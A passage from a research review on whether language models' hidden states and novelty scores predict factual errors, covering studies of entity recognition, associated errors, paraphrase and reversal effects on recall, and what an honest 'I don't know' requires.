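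One way to get better references is to take a larger sample from the task. This would probably have helped Agnimo and colleagues, but Ren and colleagues had 10,000 articles for a much narrower model, and their distances still had no measurable relation to the quality of summaries within the BBC domain. More examples show more accurately what typical text looks like, which does not help if the wrong answers also look typical.

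None of these benchmarks measured distance from the pretraining corpus itself, so they cannot rule out that doing so would work. Liu and colleagues found that a task's training set was a worse basis for the average than a point chosen without any data, which gives a defender of distance scores some encouragement. But the gain from using that point was only about 0.03, and it came from a score that mainly measures how well the embedding matches the favoured token. In the embedding comparisons with C4 and the Pile, closeness to the corpus also did not predict which questions within a task a model got right, although those comparisons used a separate encoder.

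Using correct answers as the reference is the only change that has clearly worked. Its success supports the claim that a model is likely to be wrong when its internal state is unlike its states when it was right, but not the original claim about unfamiliar inputs. The supported claim is plausible whatever the input looks like. A question about an obscure organist can be ordinary, yet the model's state while answering it may differ from its state when it recalls a fact it knows.

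A controlled experiment could separate the two claims by keeping the model, layer, formula and number of examples fixed while changing the reference set from correct answers to wrong answers or ordinary text from the pretraining corpus. If novelty matters, distance from ordinary text should predict errors about as well as distance from correct answers. If the score depends on the answers' grades instead, distance from ordinary text should fail to predict errors, while distance from wrong answers should succeed, with smaller distances indicating errors. Vazhentsev and colleagues ran part of this experiment when they compared correct answers with all answers as reference sets, and their results suggest that the grades matter. But their comparison used answers the model had already written. A developer who wants the model to decline before it answers needs a signal in the hidden state produced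 by the question alone.

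## Experiments on whether hidden states register a familiar subject or a known answer

Each layer of a language model computes a vector for each token, called the token's hidden state. Distance scores usually reduce a whole text to one vector. Researchers who study how models recall facts instead look at the hidden states of the tokens that name the subject of a question, and of the last token of the prompt, from which the model starts its answer.

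### How a model recalls a fact

Suppose the prompt is "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and the model continues with "Honolulu". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps that earlier research found behind correct answers like this one. In the early layers, the model adds stored information about Obama, such as his profession and the places he has lived, to its representation of him. In the middle layers, attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) carries this information to the last token of the prompt. In the upper layers, the model extracts the attribute that the prompt asks for, and "Honolulu" becomes the most probable next word.

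The early layers would add little information about Orlbeck. The model would still name a town, because a town's name usually follows the words "born in the city of", but hardly anything about Orlbeck would affect which town it named.

These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at Obama's name is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about his birthplace or his dentist's name. A signal at that token can show how much the model has stored about Obama, but a signal of whether it knows the requested fact can appear only at later tokens.

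### Directions that mark a recognised name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal, at the last token of an entity's name, of whether the model knows the entity. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

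Ferrando and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. For each direction, the researchers took the share of known entities that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown entities that did. Some directions were active almost exclusively on known entities, and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. The most general directions distinguished known from unknown entities across all four entity types and were in the middle layers.

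One unknown-entity direction was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Each name differs from a famous one by a single letter, number or word, so an average over a whole question would probably place the real and invented versions close together. The model's hidden states still register the difference, which is much closer to the fact-by-fact novelty that the theory called for, although this is novelty of names rather than facts.

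To find out whether the model uses these directions, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of one direction to the hidden states while the model was answering, a technique called steering. They gave the 2-billion-parameter chat model, which developers had trained to decline some questions, 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined some of them without steering. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it decline almost all of them and refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals.

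So whether the model declines to answer depends partly on whether it recognises the name. The steering was strong, with added vectors about twice as long as the hidden states. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The same directions also affected recall. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced how much the model's fact-retrieving components attended to the name, even when the model knew the entity. Failing to recognise a name may therefore prevent the model from retrieving facts it has stored. This would help to explain why, in the study by Nishida and colleagues, accuracy was lower for rarer names of the same person.

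Ferrando and colleagues also looked for directions that predict errors, using the last token before the answer and only questions the model attempted. The best direction, in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Hidden states thus contained some information about whether an answer would be right, but far less than about whether the name was familiar.

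### A refusal that recognition switches off

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has internal features, much like the directions from a sparse autoencoder, that represent being unable to answer. These features are active by default when a prompt is formatted as a conversation with a user. If the user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppresses them, and the model outputs an apology that it can't find a record of such a person. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers basketball. Artificially strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt makes the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

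This arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but does not know the answer. When a user asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Several features for known entities and answers were active on Karpathy's name, though more weakly than on Jordan's. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model refuse.

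Here familiarity gave no sign of an error and also switched off the refusal that would have prevented one. Recital listings that made Orlbeck's name familiar could have the same effect.

The Karpathy case is a single example, and it doesn't rule out that the model had stored some of his real papers. The circuit is also only part of the explanation. Interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have interesting effects, and activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

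### Errors that come from strong associations

The Karpathy answer was wrong but not arbitrary, since he and the paper are both strongly connected to the same field. Cheang and colleagues studied such errors on a larger scale. They distinguish associated errors, which come from a strong but misleading link to the subject, from unassociated errors, which hardly depend on the subject. A model makes an associated error if it says that Obama was born in Chicago, where he lived and worked for many years, and probably an unassociated one if it says that an unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

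Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were asked to complete 12,293 sentences with a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Whenever a model answered incorrectly, it processed the prompt again with attention blocked to the tokens that named the person. If the answer had depended on that person, the block should greatly change the next-token probabilities.

They measured the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original distribution, Q is the one after blocking and M is the average of the two, it is

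½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no outcomes in common. For example, if there are only two possible answers and blocking changes their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.28. If blocking changes the probabilities from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.01.

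Cheang and colleagues labelled an error "associated" if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| **Associated errors** | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| **Unassociated errors** | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's. These shares depend on a demanding threshold, which is the average subject dependence of correct answers. Many correct answers must fall below that average, so an error can depend on the subject about as much as an ordinary correct answer does and still count as unassociated.

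The two kinds of error also varied differently with the person's popularity, which Cheang and colleagues measured by monthly visits to the person's Wikipedia page. The table shows the breakdown of Llama's answers for the least and most popular of three groups.

| Popularity of the person | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest** | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| **Highest** | 52% | 14% | 34% |

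Low popularity is a useful warning sign of error, since the error rate falls from 95% in the least popular group to 48% in the most popular. But associated errors rise from 1% of all answers to 14%, and from about 1% of errors to 29%. Popularity also barely helps distinguish associated errors from correct answers. When unassociated errors are excluded, associated errors make up roughly one in six answers in the least popular group and one in five in the most popular.

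Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. When Cheang and colleagues corrupted the hidden states of the subject or of the last token, the output changed strongly for correct answers and associated errors, but much less for unassociated errors. This is a partly independent check on their categories, because they had sorted the errors by blocking attention.

They then tested how well various signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. For the internal signals, they trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors. They tested every signal on 200 of each. The table gives AUROCs for Llama.

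| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden state of the subject** | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| **Attention from the last token to the subject** | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| **Hidden state of the last token** | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| **Probability of the answer** | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| **Popularity of the subject** | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The AUROCs for Mistral were at least 0.81 for unassociated errors and at most 0.63 for associated ones. Comparing five sampled answers gave about 0.84 and 0.62 in both models. (Training the models to refuse also worked far better on unassociated errors.)

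A single overall AUROC would hide most of this difference. If a detector scored 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, it would score 0.89 on Llama's mix of errors. It would score about 0.86 on errors about the most popular people, because more of those errors are associated.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. Hidden states still carry some information about truth, since an AUROC of 0.69 is better than guessing. The probability of the answer did no better than chance on associated errors, so the weakness is not specific to hidden states. The experiments covered two fairly small models, not trained as chatbots, and four kinds of fact about people, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models or longer answers.

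### Unassociated errors cluster together

Cheang and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the prompt in layer 25 of Llama 3 8B. The average cosine similarity was about 0.2 between two correct answers and between two associated errors, but about 0.5 between two unassociated errors. They explain that when little information about the subject reaches the last token, its hidden state mostly reflects the template, which many prompts share. When a lot of information arrives, they say, the hidden states differ more because the people are different. A novelty score relies on a different pattern, in which a model's unknown cases lie far from its familiar ones.

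Errors could therefore lie closer to a centre than correct answers do. This is an inference, since Cheang and colleagues did not calculate such distances, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If every hidden state has length one and the average cosine similarity within a large group is c, the average squared distance from the group's own centre is 1 − c. That is 0.5 for the unassociated errors and 0.8 for the correct answers, so the errors are more tightly packed.

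Now suppose a developer builds a reference set from a random sample of Llama's prompts. About 60% of them would lead to unassociated errors. Treat the correct answers and associated errors, which overlap, as one group that makes up the other 40%, and let r be the average cosine similarity between a member of this group and an unassociated error. The average product of a hidden state with the centre of the reference set is then

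- 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4r = 0.30 + 0.4r for unassociated errors, and
- 0.6r + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 + 0.6r for the other answers.

A larger product means a smaller distance. The other answers could be closer on average only if r were above 1.1, which is impossible because r is a cosine similarity and can't exceed 1. The unassociated errors would therefore count as more familiar under the novelty score, even though a probe detects them most easily.

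If the reference set contained only correct answers and r were below 0.2, errors would be further from the centre than correct answers, as the score assumes. This fits the benchmark results, where using correct answers as the reference was the change that clearly helped. However, the estimate uses plain distance. Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction and could give a different ranking, so it would need a direct test.

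### Whether an associated error means that the model lacks the fact

The labels measure only how much an answer depended on the subject, so associated errors do not prove that a model can be ignorant about a familiar subject. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago may well have stored Honolulu too, and produced Chicago because it was more strongly linked to Obama.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, tried to find out at which step recall goes wrong. They tested Llama 2, Pythia and GPT-J on fill-in-the-blank questions from PARAREL. To see what a model had retrieved so far, they used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into a ranking of the whole vocabulary, as if the model were about to produce its next word.

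If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary at some layer while the model was processing the subject, the researchers concluded that the model had retrieved the answer but failed to select it, and called this an extraction error. If the right answer never ranked that high, they called it an enrichment error, because the model had not added enough knowledge to its representation of the subject. Extraction errors made up 78% of Llama 2's errors, 70% of Pythia's and 33% of GPT-J's.

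In extraction errors, the subject typically had a strong association with the right answer and an even stronger one with the wrong answer. These errors were also easier to undo. When Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's embedding, the model preferred the right answer to the wrong one it had given for 55% of the noise samples in extraction errors, but for only 14% in enrichment errors.

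The 78% probably overstates how often Llama 2 knew the answer. The top 1% of its vocabulary is 320 tokens, which could include dozens of countries when a question asks for a country, even if the model has no information about which is right. The noise might also work by weakening the wrong association rather than by bringing out the right one. Still, the results suggest that not every confident error about a familiar subject is a gap in the model's knowledge.

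*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a behavioural test close to the generous definition of Yin and colleagues. Under this test, the knowledge was accessible if the model answers correctly when the question is put in an equivalent wording. A lucky guess would also pass, so one correct answer is weaker evidence than several.

Some internal evidence also suggests that retrieval can start but go wrong. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) groups a model's internal features by function and measures how strongly the groups act together. On questions from Natural Questions, wrong answers still involved retrieval activity, but some of the groups that retrieve facts were less well coordinated than for right answers. Errors on TruthfulQA had a different pattern, which the paper interprets as too little checking of misleading premises.

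A model can therefore make an associated error whether or not it has learned the correct fact. If it gives Linz as Orlbeck's birthplace only because he often played there, it lacks the fact, and "I don't know" would be the accurate reply. If it gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, "I don't know" would prevent a false statement but also omit a fact that the model could probably produce if asked in another way.

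Some unassociated errors may also involve facts that the model has stored but does not recall, like those Calderon and colleagues found, if too little information about the subject reaches the last token. Cheang and colleagues' labels show where an answer came from, but a separate test is needed to show what the model knows.

### Recognition and correctness in newer studies

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured recognition and correctness on the same names. Brzezinka asked four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, to identify 126 athletes. A third of the athletes were famous, a third were real but obscure, and a third were invented. At the last token of the question, before the model began to answer, a probe separated the famous athletes from the obscure ones with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model.

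The models' answers were much worse than this would suggest. Brzezinka sampled five answers from each model about each athlete and counted how many of the 42 famous ones the model got right all five times. Under strict grading, the smallest model scored 0 and the largest 19. Under lenient grading, which forgave omissions and unfinished answers, they scored 6 and 33. The smallest model usually recognised a famous name but could not reliably describe the person in one sentence.

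Predicting which famous athletes a model would get wrong was also much harder. In the eight comparisons with enough data, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. With only 42 athletes and a free choice of the best layer, chance alone could produce values around 0.7, so only the highest results suggest a real signal. The models also barely used the recognition signal, declining only 2 of 2,520 questions.

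A second study by the same author, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), gives more support for using familiarity to predict errors. It covers 1,200 real Polish people and places, from the very popular to the very obscure, and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka trained a probe only to tell real names from invented ones. For the largest Bielik model, the probe's score predicted which real entities the model would mostly get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.76. The score also added predictive information beyond an entity's popularity. Comparing five sampled answers did about as well, at 0.81, but requires the model to answer first.

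The two studies differ partly because the second compares right and wrong answers across obscure subjects as well as famous ones. A familiarity signal is also well suited to questions such as "Who is X?", which ask for the best-known facts about X, because a model trained on many texts about someone is likely to have learned those facts. Familiarity should be a poorer guide to less prominent facts, such as a birthplace.

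Reading recognition from a hidden state also seems to depend less on wording than measuring the distance of a whole prompt does. When Brzezinka replaced the Polish wording around a name with English, probes trained in the other language kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC. An oddly worded question about the Eiffel Tower might therefore still register as being about something familiar. The change was mild, though, because the names stayed the same and each language had only one wording. When the test used names that the probes had not seen in training, Bielik's probes kept at least 98% of their AUROC, but those for Google's Gemma 4 models kept only 74% to 93%.

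Brzezinka also steered Gemma 4 12B, the only one of the models tested for refusals that declined questions on its own. Pushing its hidden states towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Pushing them equally far in random directions produced garbled text and no refusals. This reproduces the main result of Ferrando and colleagues in a newer model, with a larger increase in hallucination.

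Even where hidden states predict errors, they may add little to what a developer can learn from the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined several kinds of information from the output into one strong detector, then added hidden states. The AUROC rose by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Some of the earlier success of hidden-state detectors may therefore be due to comparing them with weak output-based detectors. Hidden states may still be useful when the model has to decline before it answers, because there is no output to check yet.

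### The feeling of knowing in people

People also confuse a familiar question with a known answer. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (Reder and Ritter, 1992), people practiced arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, then judged whether they could recall an answer or would have to calculate it. They had 850 milliseconds to decide, which was too short to retrieve the answer first. Their feeling of knowing followed their familiarity with the terms of the problem, not with its answer. An AFT article for teachers, *Why Students Think They Understand—When They Don't*, describes a similar experiment by Reder with trivia questions. If a question about golf contained words people had seen in an earlier task, they were likely to say they knew the answer whether or not they did. *Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics to Feelings of Knowing* (Koriat and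 Levy-Sadot, 2001) later proposed that familiarity affects the feeling early on, while the information that comes to mind affects it later, and only if the question is familiar enough to start a search of memory.

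## Experiments that reword facts the model has learned

A novelty score can also wrongly flag a question that the model can answer correctly. The oddly worded question about the Eiffel Tower would be an example if the model still answers "Paris". To find out how often wording prevents a model from giving an answer it has learned, researchers ask about the same fact in different ways.

### Ordinary rephrasing

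*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on checked paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions from four datasets. The models chose their words without randomness, so any change in an answer came from the wording of the question. Average accuracy typically changed by 0% to 5%, but many individual answers changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. After rewording, 100 of the right answers become wrong and 50 of the wrong ones become right. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 75%, although 150 results have changed. If the model declines to answer questions past a novelty threshold, and the rewording pushes every question past it, the model will withhold 750 correct answers to avoid 250 wrong ones. It also got 150 of those 250 wrong in the original wording.

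Two studies from 2025 found a similar amount of instability. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, models on average gave the same answer to every paraphrase for about 70% to 85% of questions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* reports that two 7-billion-parameter models scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower on paraphrased questions from ARC, a set of school science questions, though some answers again improved.

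A changed answer is hard to interpret. *Same Question, Different Answers* treats success on at least one paraphrase as a sign that the model knew the fact all along. Some of these successes could be luck. On a question with four options, a model that guessed separately on each of five paraphrases would get at least one right 76% of the time. A model that gives two answers nearly equal probability may also switch between them after any small change. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) claims more cautiously that a model which fails only on the paraphrase may have unstable knowledge of the fact.

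The effect also depends on the kind of rewording. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), switching between active and passive voice lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on abstract algebra by nearly 12%, while replacing words with synonyms raised its accuracy on econometrics by about 6%. Each exam subject has only about 100 questions, so chance may explain part of both changes.

The best evidence that rephrasing plain facts is harmless is still the null result of Calderon and colleagues. However, they compared overall distributions of performance, so they could have missed individual changes that cancelled out.

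The strongest current models are not fully consistent either, even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, arranged in families of four closely related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related prompts.

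Much of that drop would occur even if the variants were no harder, because a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The exam is also weak evidence about recall, because errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, on tasks such as counting the coffee mugs without steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues also built the families from prompts that at least one of five models had already failed.

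### Facts learned in one wording or several

Outsiders cannot check which wordings of a fact were in a commercial model's training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and city of work. They then trained the model further on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on the same kinds of question about the other half.

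In the simplest version, each person had one biography, and the six facts always came in the same order. After training on this text, a model with 124 million parameters could predict the first token of a fact from the words before it more than 99% of the time. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about people in the second half. Its accuracy was 33% on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, and much lower on the other facts. Making the model more than five times larger and training it on the biographies 1,350 times did not solve the problem.

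More varied biographies did.

| Biographies of each person in training | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|
| **One wording, same order for everyone** | 9.7% |
| **One wording, one random order** | 4.4% |
| **One wording, five random orders** | 70% |
| **Five wordings, same order for everyone** | 41% |
| **Five wordings, each in a random order** | 96.6% |

To explain this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's final layer at successive points in a biography. When the model was trained on a single biography per person in a fixed order, the classifier for the employer was right only about 2% of the time until just before the text gave the employer, where it was almost always right. The model had tied the employer to everything before it in the biography, rather than to the person's name. A question that contains only the name doesn't supply that context.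 When the model was trained on five wordings in shuffled order, the classifiers could predict all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared.

These questions should be close to the training data by almost any measure. The model was trained on each biography many times, and on identically phrased questions about 50,000 other people. Yet accuracy ranged from 4.4% to 96.6% across the rows of the table, even though the questions were the same in every row. The distance from a question to the nearest training text would not reveal this difference, because it does not measure how varied the text about that person was.

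Variety may also partly explain why the number of relevant documents predicted accuracy so well in Kandpal and colleagues' work. A fact that appears in 10,000 documents appears in many wordings and orders. A thousand copies of one recital programme would probably be less useful to a model than a few independent accounts of Orlbeck's life.

The 9.7% figure is probably too low for commercial models. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half rose to 86.6%, even with one biography per person. Giving only some people varied biographies also improved accuracy on the others. Ordinary pretraining data contains many questions and answers and many varied biographies of famous people, so a large model might well be able to use a fact it saw in only one wording. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) cites earlier evidence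 that small models trained on these biographies store and use facts in much the same way as large ones, which supports the explanation more than it supports the exact numbers.

### Facts asked in reverse

The best-known failure of this kind is the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues described it in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When a prompt gave the description and asked for the name, the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

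Later work found that the failure depends on how a model learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversed test where Llama scored 0%. A different method of further training raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' performance on reversed questions.

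The effect is much smaller in current models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, without intermediate reasoning, recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Reasoning before answering reduced the gap from about 9 percentage points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues also asked the questions in multiple-choice form, where reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. They conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. However, once Barrington's name is among the options, a model may instead use the fact in its original direction, from her name to the film, so success on multiple choice doesn't prove that a reverse link exists. Under either explanation the model has stored the fact, so "I don't know" would describe its state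 poorly.

A reversed question can contain almost the same words as a direct one. An embedding that averages over the tokens would probably place "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" close to the original sentence about Barrington. If so, reversing the question would barely raise its novelty score, even though it makes recall harder.

### Correct answers that the model does not produce

A model can also fail to produce a fact it has stored when the question is ordinary. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge in terms of how a model ranks answers. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 plainly worded questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong.

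Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer to the sampled ones and had their classifier, which reads the model's internal states, rank them all. For 9% of questions, the top-ranked answer was a correct one that the model had never produced. The share falls to 7.2% if one counts only questions where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%.

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.01, and it never produced "Volvo Buses", the reference answer. The classifier ranked both Volvo answers above all the wrong ones.

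Luck could explain some of these cases, since a random score would place "Volvo Buses" above all four wrong answers in the example one time in five. But luck cannot explain the overall pattern, because the classifier ranked answers better than every score based on the model's output probabilities, for all three models and all four kinds of fact, and each difference was statistically significant. The advantage averaged 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

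This knowledge is hard to use. Using the classifier to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy to 23.7%, from 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question, so the experiment doesn't show whether rephrasing would have produced the missing answers.

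### Questions in another language

Translating a question changes almost every word but keeps the fact the same. *PolyFact* (2026) notes that models often recall the same facts unevenly across languages, and that missing knowledge is not necessarily the cause. Studies of the models' internal workings point to two other causes. A model may fail to convert the question into the representation it shares across languages, or it may reach the right concept but fail to produce the right word in the question's language.

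*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) traces much of the inconsistency between languages to names. When a model did not connect the names for the same person or thing in different languages, it rarely gave consistent answers about that person or thing. Adding the English name to the question substantially improved both accuracy and consistency. A name alone doesn't contain the answer, so the models must have already known at least some of these facts. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) found that consistency also varies with language family and script, and that it has a bottleneck at a particular layer of the network.

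This agrees with what Nishida and colleagues found within English, where accuracy depended partly on how common the name in the question was. It is also relevant to the Eiffel Tower question, which is in dialect and leaves out the tower's name. A model can probably still identify so famous a building from "Gustave" and "1889". If the question described a little-known bridge in the same way, the model might not identify it, and so might not recall a fact it could have produced from the name.

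### Whether unfamiliarity predicts the loss

These experiments show that some rewordings block recall, but a novelty score is useful only if those are also the ones it marks as distant. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues came close to testing this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025). They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or putting them in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have").

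They measured how unfamiliar each version was by the model's perplexity on its text. For the OLMo models, they confirmed that perplexity was closely related to how often a statement's word sequences occur in the training data. To measure what the model knew, they trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the model's hidden states.

On simple statements in their original form, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Typos, punctuation noise and Yoda-style word order lowered the AUROC roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. Haller and colleagues trained new probes for each altered version, so old probes failing on new text cannot fully explain the decline. The decline was about as steep on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

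As rewording makes a statement less familiar, the signal of truth gets weaker even though the fact stays the same. This is the best evidence for novelty scores in these experiments. Translation did not fit the pattern. It did not measurably raise perplexity, presumably because Llama was trained on a lot of French and Spanish, but it affected the AUROC more than the other changes did. Familiarity also did not explain differences between subjects. Statements about electrical engineering had higher perplexity to begin with than statements about American history, but their signal of truth weakened less when Haller and colleagues altered them.

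The effect was steep for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and almost absent for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Typos can make a statement unclear as well as unfamiliar, since a misspelled name may no longer identify anyone. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that natural rewordings would make a better test, but explain that it is hard to generate ones that are unusual enough and still keep the meaning.

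The study does not settle the question about embedding distance, because it measured novelty by perplexity and tested how well true statements could be separated from false ones, not how well the model answered questions. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how the similarity between a reworded prompt and the original affects the predictability of the model's response. A rewording can be far from the original prompt but close to the reference set, for example if it replaces a rare phrase with a common one.

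A more direct test would start with facts that a model reliably recalls when asked in plain wording. Researchers would write perhaps ten versions of each question, ranging from slightly to extremely unusual, and record the novelty score and accuracy for each. They would compare only versions of the same question, so that differences between well-known and obscure facts could not affect the result. If the model failed more often on versions with higher novelty scores, the score would be detecting blocked recall. If it failed equally often at all scores, high scores on these questions would be false alarms.

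The existing experiments suggest that the result would depend on what the rewording changes. The experiments with biographies show that a model can recall a fact from a name once it has linked the two. Most ordinary paraphrases keep the name and ask for the same thing about it, and they lower accuracy only slightly on average. Reversing the question removes the name, while translating it or using a rarer name changes the cue, and all three can make a stored fact harder to recall. The results for Yoda's word order don't fit this pattern, because that rewording keeps the names, but they come from probes rather than the model's answers.

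## Studies of abstention and what an honest "I don't know" requires

When a question's novelty score passes the developer's threshold, the user sees a refusal, usually "I don't know", but not the score. That wording describes the model's knowledge, but the distance between the question's embedding and a reference set triggered the refusal.

### Three things a refusal can mean

A refusal can mean that the question is unlike those the developer tested, that the model does not know the answer, or that the question has no answer. When a novelty filter blocks the oddly worded question about the Eiffel Tower, the question is unlike those tested, but the model knows the answer and would have said "Paris". The question about Orlbeck's birthplace is similar to those tested, but the model does not know the answer. If someone asks for the name of Orlbeck's wife and he never married, the question has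 no answer.

The difference matters because the user could reword an unusual question, look elsewhere for an answer the model lacks, or stop looking for an answer that does not exist.

The model must have learned something about Orlbeck's life to reply that he had no wife, so that reply takes more knowledge than "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that no model will reach 100% accuracy, because some real questions are unanswerable. A later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives unlisted birthdays and impossible questions as examples. These call for different replies, because "I don't know" is accurate for an unlisted birthday, which is a real date that nobody has published, whereas an impossible question has no answer.

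Benchmarks can blur this distinction. Agnimo and colleagues used questions about invented things, on which a model passes with any reply that counts as abstaining. "I don't know of such an animal" and "There is no such animal" would presumably both pass, but the second is a stronger claim, and it would be false about a real animal that was missing from the training data.

In ordinary use, a statement is honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Whether a language model has beliefs is disputed, but Kalai and colleagues offer a measurable definition, which they call behavioral calibration. For any confidence target, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above the target and otherwise reply "I don't know". Testers can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall from the independent testing firm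 Artificial Analysis, counts a wrong answer as a hallucination when the model should have refused or admitted that it did not know. Neither definition refers to how closely a question resembles the training data.

On these definitions, "I don't know" is a claim about the model's own state, and a novelty trigger can lead to two kinds of error. The model may say "I don't know" to an unfamiliar question whose answer it knows, or it may answer a familiar question whose answer it doesn't know, which implies that it does. The second mistake may be worse in a system that sometimes declines, because users who have seen it refuse some questions have more reason to trust the answers it gives.

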